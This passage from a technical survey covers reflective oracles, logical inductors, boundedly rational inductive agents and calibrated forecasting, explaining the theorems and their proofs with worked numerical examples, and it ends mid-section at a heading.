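No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, there would be a program P that works as follows. P considers the question of whether P itself prints 1 with probability above 1/2, and computes, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1. P then prints 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. P always prints the same bit, so a reflective oracle must answer with that bit with certainty. An error of 1/3 is small enough to distinguish probability 0 from probability 1, so P prints the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction.

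The oracle that Leike and colleagues construct cannot be used to decide halting either. Suppose a program that consults it could answer each halting question correctly with probability above 1/2. For each question, one oracle query about that program would then give the correct answer with certainty. But a program that can decide halting can compute any limit-computable object, including this oracle, so it could carry out the construction in the previous paragraph.

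The oracle answers questions about what programs print, but its answers need not reveal whether a program halts. When a program never halts, the oracle may give the same answers as it would if the program printed a 0 or a 1.

Some reflective oracles do carry more information. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any probability measure, however far from computable, there is a reflective oracle with which a program can compute it. They take a program that never halts and let the oracle assign its missing probability to match the measure. If the measure puts all its probability on the sequence that records which programs halt, the oracle decides halting, so by the argument above it cannot be limit-computable. Reflective oracles therefore do not all belong to one level of the arithmetical hierarchy, and only some are limit-computable.

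### Players who learn each other's strategies

The strategies that programs can compute using a fixed reflective oracle form a class that solves the grain of truth problem. The class contains every computable strategy. A program can list the strategies in the class, because the oracle turns every program on the list into a proper strategy, including programs that sometimes run forever.

The class must also contain a prior over itself whose predictions are no harder to compute than its members' predictions. Wyeth and colleagues construct one with a program, Q, that uses its own text. For each possible action, Q computes lower bounds that converge to the weighted sum of the probabilities that all strategies in the class give to the history so far followed by that action. It divides these bounds by the probability that the completed version of Q gives to the history so far. Q gets this probability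 by querying the oracle instead of running itself, which avoids an infinite regress. The completed strategy, ζ, belongs to the class and dominates every member of it.

A player who models each opponent with ζ also has a best reply in the class, since the player can query the oracle to compare actions. The best reply may have to be randomized. Leike and colleagues note that deterministic optimal strategies always exist, but that programs with a reflective oracle typically cannot compute them.

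Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It concentrated on unknown games, which required a different kind of agent. It suggested that its methods also met Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but did not construct the class of strategies or prove this, and it wrongly required each player to know that the others were Bayesian. Their later paper supplies the proof. If every player in a computable repeated game uses ζ to model the others and plays a best reply, play eventually comes close to that of an ε-equilibrium with probability one. In matching pennies, players who care almost exclusively about the current round end up showing heads about half the time.

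The same paper extends reflective oracles from bits to any finite set of symbols. The oracle then has a cutoff for each symbol, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. A *typed* oracle does this separately for different sets of symbols, such as actions and percepts, so that players with different actions can share it.

Earlier theorems had suggested that no such class could exist. John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies meets all four of these conditions:

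- Players learn to predict each other.
- The class is closed under simple changes, such as renaming the actions.
- Each randomized strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class, whose every action the randomized strategy takes with at least some fixed probability.
- Each player has a nearly best reply in the class.

The reflective class violates the third condition. One strategy queries the oracle in round t for what the tth program on the list would do, then does the opposite. It differs from every deterministic strategy in the class in some round, so it has no counterpart.

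Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young gave a different argument, which adds a small random real number to each payoff in matching pennies. With probability one, a rational player's two actions then never have exactly equal value, so the players never randomize. But two deterministic players cannot both predict each other and both play well. Wyeth and colleagues answer that the payoffs in their setting must be computable, which rules out arbitrary real perturbations. They add that the oracle determines how to complete the programs that never halt, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two values exactly equal. The players can then randomize, and their randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

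### Games the players do not know

Bayesian players can fail to reach equilibrium if they do not know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies, where player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the time, though player 2 could win every round by anticipating the pattern. But each player may have a dogmatic prior like the ones that can make AIXI do nothing. Under this prior, any departure from the player's current policy probably leads to zero reward forever. Since both players earn some reward from their current policies, neither ever experiments.

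Thompson sampling, which draws an environment at random and acts as if it were the true one, explores enough to avoid this. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use it over the reflective class of environments, then for any ε, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of the best reply approaches 1. This holds in every computable game, even if the players do not know at first that there are other players. Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior's weights to be computable with the oracle and to sum to exactly 1, because otherwise drawing an environment might never finish.

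With a limit-computable oracle, these strategies are limit-computable, and so are mutually optimal strategies for players who know the game and each other's programs. The mutually optimal strategies are exactly optimal after every history, including histories that never occur. Players who learn by Thompson sampling typically achieve a weaker form of optimality, because they learn little about situations they never reach.

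These results depend on all the players using the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Without a shared oracle, the players would need another way to reach compatible answers to questions about each other.

### Agents that predict their own actions

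AIXI predicts its percepts but treats its own actions as choices made from outside the world. Meulemans and colleagues study *embedded* agents, which assign probabilities to whole universes that contain them, and so predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Learning about itself can then change how such an agent expects others to act.

Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. If an agent believes with probability 0.9 that its copy will make the same choice as it does, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. This agent follows *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an action by what taking it would indicate about the world. An agent that follows *causal decision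 theory* evaluates an action only by what it would cause, and defects because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. The agents in the previous sections reason causally.

Embedded agents have their own grain of truth problem. Their class of universes must contain every computable universe and every universe that combines such agents with a computable environment. Meulemans and colleagues also want it to contain as few other noncomputable universes as possible. One of their two solutions uses a reflective oracle.

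The other solution uses a new oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. It answers questions about one particular predictor, a universal mixture over programs that can consult this same oracle. The mixture leaves out the probability lost when a program fails to halt, as Solomonoff's M does, while a reflective oracle may assign that probability arbitrarily to 0 or 1. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the new oracle exists. However, all agents must share one prior, and each may consult the oracle only a bounded number of times per action. They can therefore plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can plan over an infinite future.

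Embedded agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if their priors contain a grain of truth and some further conditions hold. Each agent's policy is then nearly optimal given its own beliefs, and those beliefs nearly match what it experiences. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because an agent may still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

### A predictor inside its own class

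Reflective oracles also resolve a mismatch in Solomonoff induction, where M's predictions are harder to compute than M itself. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a predictor that dominates every measure that programs can compute with a given reflective oracle. This predictor is itself one of those measures, and so is any predictor that a program can compute from its forecasts. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the forecasts, which gives them the same level of computability as M's predictions.

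Kusum uses this closure to show that the predictor can learn from *incomplete models*, which describe only part of what happens. Suppose each odd-numbered bit records whether a day is cloudy and the next bit records whether it rains. A model might restrict the probability of rain on a cloudy day to between 0.6 and 0.8 without constraining clear days or how often it is cloudy, so the clouds may follow any pattern, including a noncomputable one.

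The proof compares the predictor with a corrected version of itself. If the model puts the probability of rain on a cloudy day between 0.6 and 0.8, the corrected version changes a forecast of 0.9 to 0.8. It copies the predictor's forecast when that forecast is within the range or the model sets no range. The corrected version belongs to the class, so dominance limits how far its total log loss can fall below the predictor's. If the model is true, each correction reduces the expected loss by at least twice the square of the correction's size. Large corrections must therefore become rare.

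If a k-bit program describes the model's limits, the expected sum of the squared corrections is at most about 0.35 × (k + C), where C is a constant that does not depend on the model. When k + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. With probability one, the errors tend to zero.

When a rule fixes some bits exactly, such as "every even bit repeats the one before", the guarantee holds for every sequence that obeys the rule. M can fail on such sequences. Normalized M succeeds, but its errors on the predictable bits can add up to infinity. The reflective predictor's errors on those bits add up to at most about 0.69 × (k + C), because the corrected version has zero log loss on them and dominance therefore limits the predictor's total log loss there. Kusum also covers rules that give only the probability of a bit. Lattimore,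 Hutter and Gavane had asked whether normalized M can learn such rules, and Kusum's proof does not answer that question.

Kusum's last theorem constructs a predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to recover every member of its class. It stores this information in its forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. If some member assigns probability p to a 1 after some string, the new predictor assigns probability 1/3 + p/3 to a 1 after the corresponding storage string. For p = 0.6, the stored value is about 0.533, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers p. Any infinite sequence begins with at most one of the storage strings, so the change affects at most one forecast along that sequence, and the new predictor still dominates the class. It remains open whether the original predictor's forecasts also contain this information.

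## Can beliefs about unproved mathematics be computed?

A reflective oracle answers questions that no program could settle, and a coherent prior over arithmetic assigns probability 1 to every theorem from the start. But an ordinary program has to assign probabilities to theorems before it has found their proofs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, prove that a program can assign probabilities to all mathematical sentences and keep revising them so that no efficient betting strategy can profit without limit. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using this method for programs that can read each other's code and must judge whether the other will cooperate before they have a proof.

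### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

The method treats probabilities as prices. Each day, a market gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.75 expresses a probability of 75%.

Theorems come from a *deductive process*, a program that adds finitely many sentences to a list each day. On day n the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters. A *plausible world* on day n labels every sentence true or false, respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and labels everything on the list true. It may contradict theorems that are not on the list yet.

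A *trader* is a program that writes a strategy each day, which is a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day's into orders to buy and sell shares. An efficient trader writes its formula for day n in time polynomial in n. The formula must be continuous, so its orders cannot jump when a price crosses a threshold.

We judge a trader by the value of its cash and shares on each day, in every world that is plausible on that day. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper bound. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

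Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50, the proof appears on day 20, and a trader buys one share a day. After 19 days the trader has spent $9.50, and in some plausible worlds its shares are worth nothing. On day 20 the proof rules out those worlds. The trader's 20 shares cost $10 and are now worth $20 in every plausible world, and each later purchase adds a guaranteed $0.50 of profit. The trader's possible losses never exceed $9.50 and its gains grow without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

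The criterion also covers sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares in A at $0.20 and ten in B at $0.30 spends $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out that if a market paid out only when a proof appeared, its prices would be estimates of whether sentences are provable. Shares in A and in "not A" could then both be nearly worthless.

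### Building the prices

For any deductive process, Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program that prints the prices of a logical inductor. It works in four steps.

The algorithm needs a list of the efficient traders, but no program can tell in general which programs run in polynomial time. It therefore lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and treats each pair as a trader. On day n, it runs the trader's program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, the trader makes no trade. The resulting list contains all the efficient traders and no others.

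The algorithm makes a version of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. Each version copies the original trader's orders but shrinks any order that could lose more money than the version has left. Suppose the $1 version could already be down $0.60 in some plausible world, and its next order could lose another $0.80 there. It has only $0.40 left in that world, so it places half the order. A program can check this because the orders mention finitely many sentences, so only finitely many combinations of truth values matter. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so its version with a large enough budget never shrinks an order and exploits the market too.

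A single "trading firm" adds up the orders of all the versions, giving the version of trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Trader k joins on day k, so the firm handles finitely many traders on any given day. Each trader's versions with sufficiently large budgets all place the same orders that day, so the program can replace the infinite sum over them with a single term. Because the versions together can lose the firm at most $2, the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, the firm gains without limit if any one version does.

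Garrabrant and colleagues set the prices using a function that takes a list of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), and limits the result to between 0 and 1. They admit that adding shares to prices is odd, but the function is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that it has a fixed point. At the fixed point, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it gains nothing in any world.

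On day n, the algorithm needs only prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. It does not need an exact fixed point, which no single program can find for every continuous function. By continuity, some list of fractions near the fixed point meets the 2⁻ⁿ limit. A program can check any list of fractions exactly, because the firm's orders come from ordinary arithmetic on the prices. The algorithm tries one list after another until one passes. Brouwer's theorem is needed only to show that the search ends.

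The firm therefore gains less than $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 + … = $1 over all days. Since the firm does not exploit the market, no efficient trader does.

### One day of trading

Suppose it is day 5, so that the permitted gain is 1/32 of a dollar, or $0.03125. The firm consists of one trader, who trades one sentence and buys 3 × (0.7 − p) shares at price p. A negative number means a sale. The search tries fractions in order of their denominators: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3 and so on. These are some of the prices it tries:

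| Price | Order | Gain if true | Gain if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Buy 0.6 | 0.300 | −0.300 |
| 2/3 | Buy 0.1 | 0.033 | −0.067 |
| 3/4 | Sell 0.15 | −0.038 | 0.113 |
| 5/7 | Sell 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.031 |

The price 2/3 narrowly fails because the trader would gain 0.0333 if the sentence were true. The first price to pass is 5/7, where the trader would gain at most 0.0306. The search stops there, so it never reaches the fixed point, 7/10, where the trader would not trade.

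*Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher 2017) describes the approximate prices as ones at which the trader buys only above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ or sells only below 2⁻ⁿ. The algorithm's check is less strict. At a price of 5/7, far above 1/32, the trader still sells a few hundredths of a share, which is acceptable because the trader can gain so little.

Suppose the trader bought one share at any price below 0.7 and sold one at 0.7 or above. At 0.69 it would gain 0.31 if the sentence were true, and at 0.70 it would gain 0.70 if the sentence were false. No price would pass, so the search would never end. The continuity requirement excludes this trader, though it allows one whose orders change very steeply around 0.7.

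The requirement also lets the market handle sentences about its own prices. For each day n, take the sentence "this sentence's price on day n is below 0.7". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the nth sentence's price on day n converges to 0.7 as n grows, and gets so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it falls on. *Market Logic I*, a later sketch of a market without classical logic built in, instead lets a trader switch abruptly from one trade to another at 0.7, as long as the trader would accept any trade between the two at exactly that price. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that suitable prices exist, but the post does not define a computable procedure for finding them.

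The price-setting step uses no logic, since it checks the firm's gain under every assignment of truth values, plausible or not. The prices of theorems rise because of the traders' budgets. If the version of a trader with a $1 budget has bought one share of a theorem at $0.50, it can risk only another $0.50 until the proof appears. After that it can risk $1.50, so traders that tend to be right gain influence over the prices.

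### What is computable

Each day's prices can be computed exactly. They are given by a finite list of sentences with a fraction for each, and every sentence not on the list has price 0.

As the days pass, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between $0.40 and $0.60, a trader holding at most one share could buy low and sell high, gaining about $0.20 each time. For similar reasons, the limiting prices are coherent with PA. No program can compute a coherent prior over arithmetic, so the limiting prices are not computable. They are limit-computable, however, because the computable daily prices converge to them, and this is the lowest level that any coherent prior can reach.

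No program can compute how fast the prices converge. The proof uses the fact that an unprovable sentence never has a limiting price of 1. To see why, first take a sentence that PA does not refute. A trader can buy one share of it when the price is below $0.50, another when it is below $0.25, another below $0.125 and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect endless shares, each worth $1 in some world that always remains plausible, and would exploit the market. So the limiting price is above 0. If a sentence is unprovable, PA does not refute its negation, so the negation's limiting price is above 0 and the sentence's limiting price is below 1.

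No program can calculate, for every sentence and margin, a deadline after which the price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. If one could, we could take any sentence and run two searches side by side. One would look for a proof, and the other for a margin and a day past its deadline on which the price is still outside that margin. Exactly one search would succeed, so together they would decide which sentences are provable, and no program can do that. This argument rules out only a single program that works for all sentences.

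### Slow prices and bad days

Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" but give no bound on it, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. If the firm traded in 50 sentences, trying only ten prices for each would mean checking 10⁵⁰ lists of prices. The definition of an efficient trader can be changed, however. A market that only has to withstand linear-time traders could run faster, but it would miss patterns that slower traders can find.

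The criterion also gives a user no assurance about the market's prices on any particular day. A logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if every price were set to 0 on day 23, because no trader can make unlimited gains from a finite number of bad days.

The criterion does guarantee that the prices eventually reflect any pattern an efficient trader could use. If a fast program writes down one theorem a day, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. If programs with the market's computing time cannot predict the digits of π better than chance, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n approaches $0.10.

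The market's prices also come to reflect trust in its own axioms, within limits. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) characters" approaches $1. The limiting price of "PA is consistent" is strictly between $0 and $1, because PA can neither prove nor refute it. The limiting prices therefore violate the Gaifman condition, which would require a price of $1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh consider it a serious weakness that the method does not account for how a claim about all numbers relates to its cases.

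The limiting prices can also be used to learn from ordinary data. If the language has symbols for a sequence of bits that the axioms don't constrain, the limiting prices assign each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's M assigns it. The reverse does not hold, because the limiting prices assign positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of PA, whereas M must assign it zero. Otherwise a program could produce such an extension with positive probability, which is impossible.

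### Other markets

The algorithm builds one kind of logical inductor by simulating a market. In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, John Wentworth argues that every logical inductor gives the same prices as some market that contains all the efficient traders.

Given prices that a trader T cannot exploit, we can add a second trader M who always places the opposite orders. Their orders cancel, so the given prices clear the market. This would work for any prices if M had unlimited money, but M would exhaust any finite budget if T's gains were unlimited. Because T cannot exploit these prices, its gains are bounded, and M can keep trading forever with a budget above that bound.

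When there are infinitely many traders, Wentworth requires only that their budgets have a finite sum. That seems too weak, since each trader's gains may have a different ceiling, and the sum of infinitely many ceilings can be infinite. The argument works if traders with high ceilings get small enough budgets. But it does not show how to calculate the ceilings, so it is an existence proof. Wentworth notes that it also does not imply that every logical inductor must work by simulating a market.

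Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh try to bet on truth, independently of any list of axioms. Valuing a share each day by checking the sentence on the numbers up to that day's date fails for some sentences. For example, "some x is at least as large as every y" is false, but it is true of the numbers up to any fixed limit, so the share would be valued at $1 forever. They prove that no computable scheme gives values that converge to 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones if it must cover all Sigma-4 or Pi-4 sentences. The impossibility already begins at Sigma-2, since such values would determine in the limit which programs halt on every input.

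One proposal ties each share to a game. The holder of a share in "some x has property A" may exchange it for a share in a finite claim such as "3 has A or 7 has A". The holder of a share in "every x has A" must accept a finite list of cases chosen by an opponent. Play continues until a calculation can settle the claim. A trader who is sure that some x has A but cannot find one gains nothing from holding the share, so prices need not match the traders' probabilities for the sentence.

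### Why beliefs are not enough for decisions

An agent with a logical inductor could estimate the expected utility of each action, conditional on taking it, and choose the best. But if the agent predictably takes action 1, the axioms refute "the agent takes action 2", and Garrabrant and colleagues can guarantee nothing about prices conditional on a refuted sentence. The agent might avoid a good action forever because of a baseless low estimate that it never tests.

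Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid such estimates. In each round, their agent picks an option from a finite set, states an estimate between 0 and 1 of that option's reward, and then receives the reward. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent did not pick.

They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two options. The safe option pays 1/2. The second option pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the safe option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was going to choose, and would therefore know that the option it was not going to choose was better. If it always chose the better option, it would be wrong about its own choice.

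Learning theory often asks for low *regret*, the gap between what the agent earned and what the best alternative would have paid. In the example above, a predictable agent's regret stays high whatever it does. Letting the agent randomize solves that problem, but low regret can then come with low earnings. Suppose an agent chooses option 1 with probability p, option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more than option 1. An agent that always chooses option 1 earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while one that always chooses option 2 has no regret but earns only 1/4. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore reject regret as the standard.

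### Hypotheses that keep their promises

Their standard compares the agent with a class of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent *rejects* the hypothesis in that round if the promised reward is higher than the agent's own estimate. The agent *tests* the hypothesis by choosing the recommended option in a round that it counts as a test. The hypothesis's *record* is the total reward received minus the total reward promised over its tests so far.

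A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. For any positive margin, the average of its estimates eventually stays below the average of its rewards plus that margin.
- It covers every hypothesis in the class. If it rejects a hypothesis in infinitely many rounds, the record of that hypothesis must fall toward minus infinity over those rounds.

The second condition requires the agent to test every hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects. In the problem with the safe option, one hypothesis always recommends that option and promises 1/2. The option pays exactly 1/2, so the hypothesis's record is always 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimates are therefore at least 1/2, and since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must approach at least 1/2. The other option pays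 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must choose the safe option in nearly every round, without ever having to consider what the other option would have paid.

The same reasoning applies to bets on π. Suppose one option pays the 2ᵗth binary digit of π in round t, and the other pays a known amount that alternates between 0.3 and 0.8. If the agent cannot predict the digits, it learns to bet on π when the known amount is 0.3 and to take the known amount when it is 0.8. Its average reward approaches (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65.

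### An auction that runs the agent

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can be such an agent whenever another program can list the hypotheses. Their agent holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis listed so far also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(t × i²) for hypothesis i in round t.

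The allowances let the agent meet both conditions. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so if the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, that hypothesis must have spent all that wealth on promises that were not met, and its record falls without limit. But the allowances paid out per round shrink to zero, and their sum over all rounds so far limits the agent's total overestimate. Over a million rounds they add up to less than 24, so the average overestimate is at most 0.000024.

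Unlike the algorithm for logical induction, the auction needs no fixed point. The agent compares finitely many bids, acts and waits for the reward, even if the reward depends on a prediction of the agent's own choice.

The program is also only slightly slower than the hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes time of order g(t) in round t, the auction takes time of order g(t) × q(t), where q must grow without limit but can do so extremely slowly. Some extra time is unavoidable. Suppose the agent itself ran in time of order g(t). Then a hypothesis could, in time of the same order, compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent could never test this hypothesis, and would reject it whenever the agent's own estimate was below 1. If that happens infinitely often in rounds with at least two options, the agent fails to cover the hypothesis.

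This is Putnam's diagonal argument applied to decisions. It also shows that, under the same conditions, no computable agent covers all computable hypotheses. This does not contradict the theorem about auctions, because no program can list exactly the hypotheses that always halt.

As with logical induction, the guarantees hold only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify how an agent should best use ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem.

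### Two such agents in a game

When two of these agents play the same game repeatedly, each learns to earn at least its *maximin* payoff, the most it can guarantee with a single fixed action. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a *folk theorem*, game theorists' term for a result showing that a wide range of outcomes is possible. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents plays with long-run frequencies as close to that pattern as desired.

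In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. The maximin payoff is 0.2, so the theorem covers the case where both agents cooperate in nearly every round. Both can always estimate 0.5 and cooperate in 90% of the rounds. In the remaining rounds, chosen at random, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other defects. The testing agent tries each action from time to time. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 then gets 0.2, so its record falls by 0.7 with each test. Both agents get at least 0.54 on average, so they do not overestimate their rewards.

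In ordinary repeated games, players cooperate because they expect to be punished later for defecting. These agents care only about the current round. They keep cooperating because they test defection only when the other player is also defecting, which the definition allows because it does not require the tested rounds to be representative of the others. This freedom makes the standard easy to satisfy but weakens its predictions. The theorem shows that cooperating pairs exist, but not that two agents built from the auction would come to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of play converge to a Nash equilibrium.

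## Can a forecaster be calibrated on every sequence?

An agent built from the auction does not overestimate its rewards on average, no matter how those rewards are determined. *Calibration* is a similar but stricter requirement for probabilities. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on for every probability forecast.

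Suppose it rains on three of the six days when a forecaster announces 70%, and on two of the four days when the forecaster announces 30%. Calibration would require 4.2 rainy days in the first group and 1.2 in the second. The errors are 1.2 and 0.8, which add up to 2, or an average of 0.2 per day. Someone who announced 50% on all ten days would have no error, since it rained on five of them. Calibrated forecasts can therefore be uninformative, but people can take them at face value. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, imagine a traveler who wants an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 70%. If the forecasts in every city are calibrated, the traveler can use this rule anywhere without studying the local forecaster's record.

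In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a forecaster who updates a coherent prior must assign probability one to being calibrated in the long run. Neither this result nor Lévy's theorem on convergence to the truth covers sequences to which the prior gives probability zero. Dawid doubted that any prior could be calibrated on every sequence, but did not rule it out.

### A sequence that defeats any deterministic forecaster

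Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. The proof makes the chance of rain depend on the forecast, so that no forecast matches the chance it produces. For example, a forecast of 20% makes the chance 70%, and a forecast of 90% makes it 10%.

Dawid gave a version without chance, in which it rains if the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Suppose a forecaster starts with 50% and then always announces the proportion of rainy days so far. Day 1 is dry, so the forecast for day 2 is 0%, and it rains. The forecast for day 3 is 50% again, and it stays dry. From then on, the forecast is 50% on every odd day, and those days are all dry. On even days the forecast is 33%, then 40% and so on, and those days are all rainy.

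In Dawid's construction, every forecast by a deterministic forecaster misses by at least 50 percentage points. Days with the same forecast have the same weather, so the misses cannot cancel, and the average error is also at least 50 points. The philosopher Gordon Belot notes that no forecaster is calibrated on every sequence even if we check calibration on only two groups of days, those with forecasts below 50% and those with forecasts of 50% or more.

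The construction resembles Putnam's diagonal argument, but it does not assume that the forecaster is computable. A halting oracle would not help.

### Letting chance pick the forecast

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated whatever happens. This holds even if an opponent, the rainmaker, chooses the weather knowing the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not the outcome of today's random draw. If the rainmaker knew the draw before choosing, he could follow Dawid's rule. The result appeared as a technical report in 1991 but was not published until 1998. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that many journals rejected it without review because it "cannot be true".

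Sergiu Hart's own proof is short. Allow ten forecasts, 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and play for 1,000 days.

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. It could work out the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest allowed forecast. Rounding adds at most 0.05 to the average error.
2. Luck adds some more. Over n days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days differs from its expected value by about √n/2 at most, on average. If each forecast comes up on 100 days, that makes 5 days per forecast and 50 in total, or another 0.05 per day. An uneven split gives a smaller total.
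3. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, some reply has an expected average error of at most 0.1.
4. The game is finite, so the minimax theorem applies. It gives a single randomized strategy that achieves 0.1 against every rainmaker.

With N allowed forecasts, N³ days are enough for an expected average error of at most 1/N. Hart stresses that the proof shows the strategy exists but does not construct it.

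The strategy is still computable, because a program can solve any finite game of this kind by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. But each day has 20 possible combinations of forecast and weather, so a table of the strategy for 1,000 days would need about 10¹³⁰⁰ entries, one for each possible history.

### A procedure that fits on a page

Foster and Hart give a procedure that anyone could carry out by hand. The forecaster chooses among the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and tracks each one's error so far, which is the proportion of rainy days among the days with that forecast, minus the forecast itself. An unused forecast counts as having no error. If some forecast has no error, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, the error at 0% must be positive and the error at 100% negative, so somewhere on the list a forecast with a positive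 error is followed by one with a negative error. The forecaster picks one of these two at random.

Suppose it has rained on 36% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 38% of the days with a 40% forecast. The errors are +6 and −2 percentage points. The procedure is to announce 30% with probability 1/4 and 40% with probability 3/4, so the expected past error of the announced forecast is 1/4 × 6 + 3/4 × (−2) = 0. Rain would worsen the record at 30% and improve it at 40%, and a dry day would do the reverse. These effects cancel on average, except for a small remainder due to the ten-point gap between the forecasts.

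The long-run expected error is at most 5 percentage points. No method does better with these eleven forecasts, because if the chance of rain is 5% every day, every allowed forecast is at least 5 points off.

| | Hart's proof | Foster and Hart's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| What it delivers | Existence of a strategy for a fixed number of days | A rule for every day, with no fixed end |
| Guarantee | Expected average error of at most 1/N after N³ days | Expected average error of at most 1/(2N) in the long run |
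| What the forecaster must do | Solve an enormous game | Compare one running error per forecast |

All the numbers in the procedure are fractions, so a program that can flip coins can follow it exactly. Foster and Hart call the procedure "backcasting" because each forecast is chosen only to offset past calibration errors, not to predict the weather.

### How fast can the error shrink?

Under Hart's bound, the total error over T days grows no faster than T^(2/3). For about 25 years nobody knew whether a forecaster could do better. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024), by Yuval Dagan and colleagues, proved that the exponent can be lower, without specifying by how much. It also proved that no forecaster can guarantee an exponent below 0.54389.

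The improvement comes from using today's forecast to cancel old errors. Suppose it has rained too often on days with a 40% forecast, and today's chance of rain is 35%. Forecasting 40% again produces an expected error in the opposite direction. But this requires the forecaster to know that today's chance is 35%. Dagan and colleagues removed this requirement with Hart's minimax step, so their proof shows that the better forecaster exists but gives no practical way to run it.

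Two years later, *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gave an algorithm that replaces the unknown chance of rain with an estimate and corrects for the resulting errors. Its total running time is about T^3.5. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294, again using the minimax step. Over a million days, ignoring constant factors, this lowers the bound on the total error from 10,000 to about 9,500. The lower bound is about 1,800, so the best rate is far from settled.

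### Many checks at once

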